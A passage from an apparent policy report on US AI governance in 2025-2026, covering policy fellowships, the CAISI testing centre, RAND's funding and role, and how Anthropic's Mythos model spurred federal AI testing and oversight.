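Fellowships also continued, with more emphasis on security and on working with conservatives. In January 2026, the U.S. Senate's list *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* still included Horizon's programme. Horizon ran a workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank with its own Conservative AI Policy Fellowship (Horizon Institute for Public Service, *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop*, 2026). GovAI set up a Washington programme that emphasises "bipartisan engagement" (GovAI, *DC Winter Fellowship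 2027*). Weeks after the June 2026 order, Horizon was recruiting experienced specialists for a new fellowship in executive branch offices that work on AI security.

CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, still wanted outside help in December 2025, when it invited guest researchers and non-profit partners to work with it (ExecutiveGov, *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*). In April 2026, however, the administration changed its mind about having a former Anthropic researcher lead the centre (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

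RAND kept its funding but seems to have lost its role in drafting presidential orders. In May 2025 Open Philanthropy gave it another $2.5 million, part of it for training people in technology policy (Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025)). Horizon's account of the June 2026 order doesn't mention RAND. According to that account, the Office of the National Cyber Director led much of the drafting, and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pushed for a voluntary framework.

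Anthropic's Mythos model did more to bring back federal testing than fellowships, think tanks or bill sponsors did. Treasury had done little on AI policy before, but on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called together the heads of the largest banks. Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026) found that officials now justified testing more by immediate national security risks than by existential dangers. The government already had a testing centre and working relationships with AI companies, both of which people from the safety community had helped build under Biden.
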